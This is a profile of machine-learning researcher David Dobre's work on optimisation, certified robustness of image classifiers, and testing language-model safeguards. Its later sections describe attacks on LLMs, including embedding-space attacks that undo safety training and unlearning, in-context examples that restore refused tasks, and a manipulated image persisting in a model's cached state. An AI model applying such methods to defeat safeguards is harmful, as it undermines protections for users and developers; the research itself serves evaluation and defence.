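# David Dobre: research on the adversarial robustness of language models

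## Dobre's studies, collaborators and path into AI safety

David Dobre is a PhD student in machine learning at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. Dobre studies adversarial robustness, which is how well a model behaves as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Since late 2023, most of Dobre's papers have concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some test whether the models' built-in safeguards hold up under attack, and others propose better safeguards. Dobre has written nearly all of these papers with Gauthier Gidel, an assistant professor at the same university.

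Dobre came to machine learning from physics. They hold an undergraduate degree in physics, with a minor in computer science, from Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, according to ServiceNow AI Research's profile page *David Dobre*. They also have experience in software development, computer vision (getting computers to interpret images) and geospatial data (data tied to places on the Earth's surface). Mila's profile page *David Dobre* lists AI safety among their research topics, along with deep learning, generative models, natural language processing and representation learning. Alongside their PhD, Dobre is a visiting researcher in the Adversarial Testing & Risk Evaluation group at ServiceNow AI Research, the research arm of an American business-software company.

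### What an attack on a model is

A publisher might want a chatbot that discusses its detective novels but never names the murderer. It could train a general language model further on examples in which a reader asks for the ending and the chatbot declines. Safety training works the same way, but it teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests rather than requests for spoilers. If a reader then adds an odd string of words to the question and the chatbot names the murderer, the altered question is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output.

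How much this should worry the publisher depends on what the reader had to know and do. Researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. A reader on the publisher's website wants the murderer's name, sees only the chatbot's replies, and can change only the wording of the question. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, inspect and run. If the publisher has released one, the same reader can examine every step of the computation and interfere with it. A chatbot might resist the website visitor for years and fail within minutes against someone who downloaded it, so calling it "robust" means little without specifying the attacker.

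Researchers first met the problem in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, trace the discovery to papers of 2014 and 2015, which showed that tiny, calculated changes to an image could switch the label a classifier gave it. Here the threat model has an exact form. Write the image as a list of pixel values *x*, each between 0 and 1. The attacker may submit any altered image *x′* in which no pixel has moved by more than a fixed amount ε:

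|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

ε = 8/255 is a common limit and appears in the image papers Dobre co-wrote. An ordinary image file records brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by at most eight steps, which a person will hardly notice. Within that limit, the attacker searches for the version of the image on which the classifier does worst. Calculus makes this constrained optimisation problem tractable, because anyone who has the model's parameters can work out how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, then change all the pixels at once in the directions that increase the classifier's error.

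Text can't be nudged in this way, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "butler" to "gardener". But a language model represents each piece of text by an embedding, a list of numbers, and between any two embeddings there are endless other lists that correspond to no word. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can feed it these in-between lists directly, and the methods from image research work again. As Dobre and colleagues note, though, the result does not translate back into text, so nobody could type it into the publisher's website or hide it in a document. Models that accept pictures as well as text are also exposed to these methods, because an outsider can send them a picture, which is a list of numbers.

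### From optimisation to language models

ML Anthology's index page *Dobre, David* has nine entries from 2022 to 2025. They cover eight pieces of work, because one appeared first at a workshop (a smaller meeting attached to a conference) and then at a main conference. Dobre is second author on six of the eight, third on one and fourth on one. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. Gidel is a co-author of all eight.

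The earliest, *Clipped Stochastic Methods for Variational Inequalities with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, appeared in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, with Eduard Gorbunov as first author. It is about optimisation algorithms and falls within Gidel's main area of research, which Mila's profile page *Gauthier Gidel* describes as "at the intersection of game theory, optimization and machine learning". A game in this sense is any situation in which several parties adjust their choices at the same time, each with its own objective. A variational inequality is a general way of writing down the point at which none of them gains by changing its choice.

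Attack and defence fit that description well because the attacker alters inputs to raise a model's error while the trainer adjusts parameters to lower it. Gidel's publication list shows that they were already working on the overlap between optimisation and adversarial robustness before Dobre's first paper with them. *Adversarial Example Games* came out in 2020, a theoretical paper on how easily adversarial examples arise in simple random networks in 2021, and *Online Adversarial Attacks* in 2022.

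Dobre's first paper on robustness followed in 2023. Thomas Altstidl led it, and the co-authors included Björn Eskofier, Gidel and Leo Schwinn. It dealt with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size alters a classifier's answer on a given input. Altstidl also led the follow-up paper, which NeurIPS published in 2024.

Schwinn, who works at the Technical University of Munich, collaborated with Dobre on both the image papers and the language-model papers. In October 2023 Schwinn, Dobre, Gidel and Stephan Günnemann, another robustness researcher in Munich, released *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, with Schwinn as first author. Schwinn and Günnemann had long experience of how robustness claims go wrong. The four argued in the abstract that the robustness of neural networks remained "vastly unsolved" after a decade of research,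 in large part because faulty tests had made new defences look stronger than they were. They expected the same problem with ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Schwinn was also first author, and Dobre second, of *Soft Prompt Threats*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper on attacks through the embeddings of open-weight models.

The order of these papers shows the change of subject but not the motive. The move does coincide with a turn in the field at large. Much of the early work on attacking language models that Dobre and colleagues cite dates from 2023, the first full year in which ChatGPT was on the market. Gidel moved the same way: in April 2025 they gave a talk entitled "Adversarial Training for LLMs' Safety Robustness" at IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, a workshop of a Montreal research consortium. (Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them.)

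Dobre did not drop the earlier subjects at once. *Sarah Frank-Wolfe*, on optimisation under constraints, appeared in 2024 at ICML, another of the main conferences, with Aleksandr Beznosikov as first author, Dobre second and Gidel third. Gidel has long worked on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and the first item on Gidel's list is a French text on extending it. Dobre co-wrote papers that year on optimisation, certified image classifiers and the safety of language models, so "widening of interests" describes the path into AI safety at least as well as "switch" does.

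Sophie Xhonneux, a researcher at Mila, brought the focus on safety training to Dobre's work. Xhonneux was first author and Dobre second on two papers. In the first, from 2024, they worked with Michael Noukhovitch, Jian Tang, Gidel and Dhanya Sridhar to study whether examples placed in a prompt can lead a model to perform tasks it was trained to refuse. A version titled *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* appeared at an ICML workshop that year. In the second, which appeared at an ICLR workshop in 2025, Xhonneux, Dobre, Mehrnaz Mofakhami, Schwinn and Gidel proposed the red flag token, a special symbol added to a model's vocabulary that the model learns to emit when its output is harmful. Xhonneux was also third author of *Soft Prompt Threats*, between Dobre and Gidel, so by 2024 the Montreal and Munich collaborations shared some members.

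Dobre also worked with a larger team on *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*. The term red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers can measure and repair the faults. To make that search more varied, the team used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. Co-authors Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, and Moksh Jain were among the researchers who introduced GFlowNets in 2021, and a third co-author, Nikolay Malkin, has worked on methods for training them. Seanie Lee led the paper, which went to a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and to the main ICLR conference in 2025. Dobre is fourth of eleven authors, which suggests a smaller part than in the work with Schwinn and Xhonneux, though author position doesn't show what Dobre contributed.

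### ServiceNow and the papers of 2026

Dobre is the first author of the October 2026 paper on visual memory attacks. The five co-authors are Schwinn and Gidel, who also worked on the earlier papers, and Spandana Gella, Perouz Taslakian and Pierre-André Noël from ServiceNow AI Research. Dobre and colleagues found that a manipulated image can keep influencing a model's answers after the surrounding software has removed the image from the conversation, because the model still holds intermediate results it computed while the image was there.

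Such results have practical importance for ServiceNow because much of its recent research concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model browses websites or operates other software on a user's behalf. These agents constantly take in text and pictures from strangers. ServiceNow AI Research's *Publications* includes several earlier works on this danger, including *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents against changing security threats, and *Malice in Agentland* (2026), on hidden backdoors in the supply chain for AI agents. Dobre is not on record as a contributor to either, but they show the kind of research going on around the visiting post.

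The October paper had several sources of funding. Mitacs, a Canadian non-profit that funds research placements between universities and companies, supported the work through its Accelerate programme. Dobre is partly funded by a scholarship from the FRQNT, the Quebec government's fund for research in the natural sciences and technology. Schwinn acknowledges a grant from Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder, and Gidel holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research position funded under Canada's national AI strategy.

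Dobre's ServiceNow profile lists a second 2026 paper, *Koala Science: A Platform for AI Reviewers in the Wild*, from a NeurIPS workshop that year. The title suggests it concerns AI systems that review scientific papers, which would make it unlike everything else Dobre has published. ServiceNow AI Research doesn't link to the paper, and the title and venue don't show whether the platform is related to attacks on models.

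## Early work on optimisation and guaranteed robustness

Dobre's three conference papers on optimisation and certified robustness appeared between 2022 and 2024, and none of them involves language models.

### Training two models against each other

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator distinguishes them from real photographs. Whenever one network improves, the other's task changes.

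A much smaller game has the same structure. One player picks a number *u*, the other picks *v*, and the first pays the second *uv*. The first player's cost rises with *u* at the rate *v*. The second player's cost is −*uv*, which rises with *v* at the rate −*u*. Stacking these two rates gives *F*(*u*, *v*) = (*v*, −*u*). At (0, 0) both entries are zero, and neither player can gain by moving alone. Finding a point *x*\* where *F*(*x*\*) = 0 is the simplest kind of variational inequality. If the players must stay inside a permitted set, the condition becomes ⟨*F*(*x*\*), *x* − *x*\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every permitted *x*.

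The obvious way to look for this point is gradient descent-ascent, in which each player steps against its own gradient. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the players move to (1, 0.1), slightly further from the solution, and keep spiralling outwards. The extragradient method uses (1, 0.1) only as a trial point, computing the gradients there and applying them from (1, 0). This leads to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer to the solution than (1, 0).

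In practice, computing an exact gradient over a large data set takes too long, so the software estimates it from a small random batch, which adds noise. When the noise is heavy-tailed, most estimates are roughly right but a few are very wrong, and a single bad one can move the parameters far from useful values. A method can therefore perform well on average over many runs and still ruin some of them, which is a problem for someone who can only do one run.

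Gorbunov, Danilova and colleagues (2022), in *Clipped Stochastic Methods for Variational Inequalities with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, studied a simple remedy that engineers already used. The paper lists Gorbunov, Danilova and Dobre as equal contributors. Before each step, the algorithm shortens any gradient estimate *g* that is longer than a limit λ:

clip(*g*, λ) = min(1, λ/‖*g*‖) · *g*

Here ‖*g*‖ is the length of the estimate. If the length is 100 and λ is 5, the factor is 5/100 = 0.05, so the algorithm moves one-twentieth as far in the same direction. An estimate of length 3 stays unchanged. However, the clipped estimates no longer average out to the true gradient, so the proof requires a λ large enough not to clip the true gradient but small enough to shorten the outliers.

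The main result is a high-probability guarantee. Choose a target error ε and an acceptable chance of failure β. For the clipped extragradient method, Gorbunov and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − β, the number of gradient calculations needed is of the order of

max(*LR*²/ε, σ²*R*²/ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. *L* limits how fast the gradients change from place to place, *R* is an upper bound on the distance from the start to the solution, and σ² is a bound on the variance of the noise. When noise dominates, halving the target error quadruples the work. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison, since β enters only through a logarithm. Cutting the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles ln(1/β). A guarantee derived from average performance could require a hundred times the work, or more.

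The only earlier result of this type for such problems, from 2011, assumed light-tailed noise and a bounded region. Gorbunov and colleagues needed neither assumption, but they did assume that the noise has finite variance within a ball around the solution, which the clipped algorithm is unlikely to leave. The game must also satisfy a structural condition, usually monotonicity, ⟨*F*(*x*) − *F*(*y*), *x* − *y*⟩ ≥ 0, which the *u* × *v* game satisfies with equality. The paper also covers some non-monotone games and proves similar rates for clipped descent-ascent under a different condition, which the *u* × *v* game does not meet.

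A GAN built from deep networks may not meet any of these conditions, so the team tested experimentally whether clipping helps. They trained one GAN on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found heavy-tailed gradient noise. They scored the generated images by Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better. The best clipped run reached 19.65, compared with 67.37 for the best run of ordinary descent-ascent. The ordinary method diverged in four of the ten settings they tried, while none of the clipped runs diverged. With StyleGAN2, a larger model trained on photographs of faces, the unclipped runs scored around 320 and produced only noise. The best clipped run reached 72.68 and produced recognisable faces.

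Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that the StyleGAN2 comparison is lopsided, because they searched a narrow range of settings that suited clipping. They were not trying to beat Adam, the algorithm most people use to train GANs. Adam also shrinks oversized steps, and the results suggest that this is part of why it works so well.

### Staying inside a boundary

Some training problems restrict the model's parameters. A common constraint limits the sum of their absolute values, which drives many of them to zero and leaves a simpler model. An ordinary gradient step can move the parameters outside the permitted region. The standard fix is projection, which moves them to the nearest permitted point, but this is slow for some regions.

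The Frank–Wolfe method, from 1956, needs no projection. In each round it replaces the objective with a straight-line approximation, finds the permitted point *s* where that approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there:

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = *x* + η(*s* − *x*), with η between 0 and 1.

If the region is convex, it contains the whole line from *x* to *s*, so the algorithm can't step outside it. Under the fixed-total rule, finding *s* takes little more than picking the largest entry of the gradient.

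The gradient itself is still expensive when there are *n* training examples. Beznosikov, Dobre and Gidel (2023), in *Sarah Frank-Wolfe*, combined the method with an estimate called SARAH, which updates the previous estimate using a randomly chosen example *i*:

*g*ₙₑₓₜ = *g* + ∇*fᵢ*(*x*ₙₑₓₜ) − ∇*fᵢ*(*x*)

The two points are close together, so most of the noise in the two gradients cancels. Errors still build up, so the algorithm occasionally recomputes the full gradient to remove them. A second version avoids full gradients by storing the latest gradient for every example, which takes more memory.

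Beznosikov and colleagues proved that, for convex objectives (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), both versions need on the order of *n* + √*n*/ε gradient calculations, up to logarithms, compared with *n*/ε for classical Frank–Wolfe. With 10,000 examples and a target error of 0.001, that is about 110,000 calculations instead of 10 million, ignoring constants. For non-convex objectives the order is *n* + √*n*/ε², provided the batches contain about √*n* examples. Both were the best rates known for projection-free methods that sample their data. On five public data sets, the new algorithms performed as well as or better than competing methods. The work has little direct use for attacks on images, because projecting onto the pixel limit is already easy and only requires moving each pixel to its nearest permitted value.

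### From a margin to a guarantee

Testing a defence by attacking it shows only whether it withstands the attacks tried. Researchers evaluate adversarial training this way, and later attacks have often lowered the robustness first reported for it. A certificate is a proof that a defence withstands every attack within a set limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The proof can be very short. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 0.7 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and less for everything else. Its Lipschitz constant *L* is the most that the list of scores can move for each unit of change in the picture. Take *L* = 1. The fastest way to close the gap is for "cat" to fall and "dog" to rise by the same amount *a*. That moves the list of scores a distance of √2 · *a* and narrows the gap by 2*a*, so the gap shrinks at most √2 times as fast as the picture changes. The label is therefore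 safe within a radius of

(0.7 − 0.5) / (√2 · *L*) = 0.2 / 1.4142 ≈ 0.1414.

This is just above 36/255 ≈ 0.1412, one of the two limits in the papers Dobre co-wrote. Distance here means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The other limit, known as an ℓ∞ limit, allows each pixel to change by at most 8/255.

The second limit lets an attacker change an image far more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly across them, shifts each value by less than one brightness step, while the ℓ∞ limit allows every value to shift by up to eight steps at once. Certified accuracies for the two limits are therefore not comparable.

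A large margin does not by itself guarantee robustness. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe an ordinary network with a margin of 10.2 on one picture, where a change of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate the margin. A network with *L* = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same picture. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on *L*, but for an ordinary network the bound is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is useless. Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce wide margins. A certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model both labels correctly and certifies at the chosen radius.

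### What generated pictures add

Other researchers had already improved adversarial training by adding images generated by diffusion models. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same method would help certified classifiers, using one, five and ten million generated images. The 2024 NeurIPS version, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, added smaller amounts, down to 50,000, and a comparison with adversarial training. Altstidl and Schwinn had the idea, and Altstidl ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Dobre supplied extra computing power for some experiments and, like all the authors, helped to interpret the results and edit the text.

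The team retrained four existing designs, two for each limit. The image generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training pictures, so the experiment used no outside photographs. In each pass through the data, 70% of the pictures were generated and 30% were real.

For ℓ2 at 36/255, the best network had a certified accuracy of 69.05% on the test pictures, 3.95 percentage points above the earlier result used for comparison. Its ordinary accuracy, with no attacker, was 81.42%. For ℓ∞ at 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 41.78%, a gain of 1.39 points, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.75%. The ℓ2 figure was not quite a record by the time of the conference paper, which cites a 2023 result of 70.1% that also used generated pictures.

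The smaller gain should be treated with some caution, because Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or slightly different settings can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, and they were able to run each configuration only once. Comparisons within a single design are more convincing. The certified accuracy of SortNet, the best ℓ∞ design, rose from 36.50% to 41.78% when they added generated images and changed nothing else.

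The gain depended largely on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on its training pictures and on new ones. SortNet normally trains with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to stop it from memorising. Without dropout, the gap widened from 4.16 to 12.89 points and certified accuracy fell from 39.72% to 37.44%. With the generated pictures added, the version without dropout reached 41.71%, compared with 41.32% for the version with dropout. A network that overfits has spare capacity, which more data lets it use. Across the experiments, the models whose gap shrank most tended to gain most, although the exact relation varied by design.

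Certified accuracy hardly changed beyond about one million generated images, whatever the size of the network. With adversarial training, by contrast, an earlier study had gained about 2.5 points by going from one million to 100 million. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the limit on *L* itself keeps training and test performance close together, which leaves little gap for more data to close. They found that once there was enough data, training for longer was the most dependable way to improve.

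Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Gains of that size clearly did not continue from one to ten million images in the 2024 experiments, so the two findings may apply to different ranges of training set size.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the ℓ2 limit has been quick. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 36/255, including those from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

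| Work | Generated pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altstidl and colleagues (2024) | yes | 81.42% | 69.05% |
| Lai and colleagues (2025) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Lai and colleagues (2025) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The 2026 results fit the advice in the 2024 paper. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their network without adding data, ordinary accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell. Adding generated images solved the problem. They also reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder dataset that Altstidl's team had left out because only one of their four designs supported it.

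Progress has been slower under the ℓ∞ limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 35.84% at 8/255, below the 41.78% from 2024, though with a different family of methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this setting out of a comparison on the ground that Lipschitz-based methods, the kind Altstidl's team used, are the undisputed leaders there. Adversarial training has reached about 74% under the same limit, but without a guarantee.

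A certificate for one limit also offers little protection beyond it. Lai and colleagues certified a network on 70.6% of pictures for ℓ2, but its accuracy fell to 21.0% when they attacked it within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Faults in the software can undermine the proof too. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable faults in the reference code for GloRo, the method behind one of the four designs in the 2024 study. In one demonstration, the faulty code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a given radius, even though researchers could find adversarial examples within that radius for most of the digits.

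### Why text is harder

All of this relies on a meaningful notion of a small change. For text, the size of a change is usually measured by counting. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the certified radius of a text classifier as the number of words or word-pieces that an attacker may replace without changing the label. That suits a spam filter facing a few altered words, but it is much less useful for a chatbot, whose users can reword a harmful request completely. A guarantee for a small region around a word's embedding doesn't solve the problem either, since the region may contain no other word's embedding.

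Another obstacle is that language models rely on attention, an operation that lets each word draw on the others, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with certificates comparable to those of the image networks. A different certification method adds random noise to the input and takes a majority vote over the answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the usual bell-curve noise has no clear meaning for words, so the method must be adapted for text.

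Chatbots also produce whole passages, whereas a classifier produces one label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, describes how changing one word alters the probabilities of every word after it. A certificate that required identical wording would be too strict, because a model can decline a request in many acceptable ways. A useful certificate would have to cover the meaning of the reply, and no simple margin between two scores measures that.

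## Testing whether safeguards and deletion hold

Researchers cannot yet certify chatbots the way they certify image classifiers. They have to test a chatbot's safeguards by attacking them, and the result depends on how good the attack is. Dobre's first paper on language models was about this problem.

### What went wrong with image defences

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) based its warning about weak tests of chatbots on what had happened in image research. Later evaluations had found flaws in most published image defences, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

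The remedy was known by 2018. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published that year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They also suggest running many attacks on each image and counting the most damaging one. If two attacks each fool a classifier on half the images, but on different halves, its accuracy is 50% against either attack alone and zero against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

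Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put the logic in a formula. Xhonneux and Gidel are among the authors of this position paper, though Dobre is not. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the quantity to measure is the largest change in output that any permitted input *x′* can cause:

δ\*(*x*) = max *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)), taken over every permitted *x′*,

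where *d* is the distance between two outputs. An attack that causes a change of a certain size proves that δ\* is at least that large, and a certificate proves that it is no larger than some limit. A failed attack proves nothing, so a lazy test makes a model look safer than it is.

### Describing the attacker

The 2023 paper recommends that evaluators state six things about the attack they tested. Here, a system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer places before the user's text, and tokens are the words and pieces of words a model reads.

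| What to state | Narrowest case | Broadest case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Written to stop this attack | None |
| Input prompt | Attacker adds to a fixed request | Attacker controls the whole input |
| Input types | Text only | Images or audio too |
| Target | One exact reply | Any unwanted behaviour |
| Token budget | A set number of changes | No limit |
| Attack stage | Ordinary text | Embeddings |

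Omitting the system prompt can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on the same model with several reasonable set-ups. It succeeded on between 71% and 85% of requests with a system prompt and on 47% without one.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend keeping the limits on the attacker as loose as is reasonable, since a defence built for a narrow threat model is likely to fail outside it. They demonstrated this on a defence with a proven guarantee. The proof assumed that the attacker's input would contain a given harmful request word for word, but a real attacker need not keep the wording. Schwinn and colleagues got round the defence in less than a day, although they did not evaluate it fully because its code was not yet available. They describe the guarantee as broken. The proof still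 holds for the attacker it assumes, but few people who see a defence called "certified" would expect such a restricted attacker.

Later papers that Dobre co-wrote show how much the choice of attacker matters. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training in the open-weight models it tested did not withstand an attacker with full access. *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that examples in a prompt could undo refusals in some models but not in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. In the October 2026 attack, an image keeps its influence after the software has removed it. Dobre and colleagues found that recomputing the model's retained internal state stops this attack. The result suggests that the 2023 list needs a new entry for how long the attacker's input stays in the conversation.

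### The case for simple tests

Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful depends partly on the reader's age, education and culture, whereas an image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers could make progress without agreeing on what counts as harmful, provided they all used the same simple benchmarks. They pointed to two existing sets of requests. In one, the attacker has to make the model produce an exact piece of text, so checking success takes no judgement.

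The 2023 paper acknowledges the risk that developers will tune their defences to a narrow benchmark and learn little about other threats. It proposes adding new test sets over time and comparing the scores, as image researchers did when they built a second version of ImageNet. The drop from the old set to the new one gives an idea of how bad the overfitting is. Beyer and colleagues later confirmed the danger for language models, finding that a model looks more robust when its training and test requests come from the same data set. They want fixed, separate sets for training and testing, and fresh hidden test sets at regular intervals.

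Schwinn and colleagues extend the argument in the 2025 position paper, saying that most evaluations confuse what a developer wants a model to do with how hard it is to make the model do something else. For instance, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems separately, such as whether an attacker can make a model use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harm in general.

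Another of their proposals is to train a model to withhold a secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. The detective-novel publisher could train its chatbot to name the murderer only after a secret phrase, then test whether an automated attack can extract the name. Since the evaluators know that at least one input works, they can attribute a failure to the attack's search method. Image researchers relied on a different check, which was to remove all limits on the attacker. Such an attacker can always fool an image classifier by swapping in a different picture, so a defence that survives must have been tested badly. The hidden input would help to replace this check for text, where automated attacks in early 2025 were still so weak that they often failed even without limits.

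Schwinn and colleagues also present objections to their own position. A real chatbot usually sits behind filters and monitoring, and attackers target the whole system. People have found simple weaknesses that automated attacks missed. Models also change so quickly that a solution to a small, well-defined problem may be obsolete before anyone can use it. These objections seem right about the limits of using simple tests to judge a product's safety, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that researchers need such tests to find out which attack methods work best.

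### Noise in the results

Most public sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. Its measured success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so another attack that scores 55% on the same set may be no better.

Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. Evaluators usually have another language model, known as a judge, decide whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), for which Schwinn is the corresponding author, compared four judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The sample contained only replies that a further judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so the figure doesn't measure the judges' everyday accuracy. It does apply to claimed attack successes,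 many of which turned out to be false alarms. *Soft Prompt Threats*, by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, used one of the four judges to count successes against safety training, so some of those counts may be too high.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a software toolbox intended to make evaluations more comparable. It includes 12 attacks and six data sets, and a companion package contains 13 judges.

Even with shared software, defences need to be tested against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with stronger, adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so faulty judges can't explain the result. The result supports the 2023 warning. It also suggests that a benchmark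 can fix the list of harmful requests but shouldn't fix the attacks, because a defence that faces only old attacks has hardly been tested. Eight months earlier, the position paper had predicted that few researchers would have the money or the incentive to check other people's defences on this scale. The main contributors to the 2025 study included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the worry about universities may still be justified.

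### Knowledge that a model was supposed to lose

Privacy law gives developers a reason to remove personal data from models they have already trained. Unlearning means trying to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Tests of unlearning can mislead in the same way as tests of safeguards, because a model that fails to answer a question once may still contain the answer.

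In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues audited a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to write 55 short-answer questions and checked them by hand. When asked to name Harry's two best friends, the model answered "Sarah and Tom". After the team attacked the model through its embeddings, without giving it any information about the missing answers, it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

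The audit counts a question as recovered if the right answer appears in any of several attempts. Schwinn and colleagues call this the cumulative attack success rate. Their reason is that one leak is enough when the information is sensitive. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that leaks a secret with probability *p* = 0.05 per test will usually pass a single test, but the chance that it leaks at least once in *n* = 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

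| Model and test | Attempts per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary questions | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, ordinary questions | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, audit | 20 or 100 | 30.9% |

The audit's entry is uncertain because the main text gives 20 attempts for all experiments, but the appendix describes checking the output at each of 100 steps in the unlearning tests.

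The audit shows that much of the knowledge survived unlearning, but not that nearly all of it did. Schwinn and colleagues stress that the audited model's score of 30.9% is close to the original model's 34.5%, but the audited model had many attempts at each question and the original had only one. When the team combined the audit with repeated sampling, the unlearned model reached 38.2%, more than the original had scored. Unlearning is very unlikely to have added to the model's knowledge of Harry Potter, so the extra attempts probably raised its score. A fair comparison would give the original model as many attempts, but the paper reports no such score.

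Repeated sampling alone recovered 27.8% without special access to the model's internals, though the team did tune how random the answers were. With 55 questions, the 95% confidence interval around the embedding attack's 30.9% runs from roughly 19% to 45%, so the experiment can't establish that the attack beats repeated sampling. The rise from 3.6% is far too large to be chance. The attack also worked on questions that weren't used to prepare it, with a best score of 28.6%, compared with 7.2% and 9.0% for two earlier extraction methods.

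The results also show that the formula stops applying when the chance of recovering an answer varies between questions. If every question had the same 3.6% chance on each attempt, 100 attempts would recover about 97% of the answers. Sampling recovered only 27.8%, so the chances must be very uneven, with some answers easy to recover and most unrecoverable however often the question is asked. The original model could not answer many of those questions either.

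Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned repeated sampling into a general test. If *S*₁ to *Sₖ* are scores for how much each of *k* answers gives away, their measure is the expected value of the highest one:

leak@*k* = E[max(*S*₁, …, *Sₖ*)].

When each score is either 0 or 1, this is the expected cumulative success rate. Across three standard benchmarks, almost all existing unlearning methods leaked more as *k* grew. One of the examples also shows why a control is needed. Asked which number would replace bus route 666 in Poland, a model retrained without the relevant news articles still produced the right answer, 669, in one of 64 samples, possibly by chance. Some of the recovered Harry Potter answers could also be due to chance, although a name like Hermione Granger is much harder to guess than a bus number.

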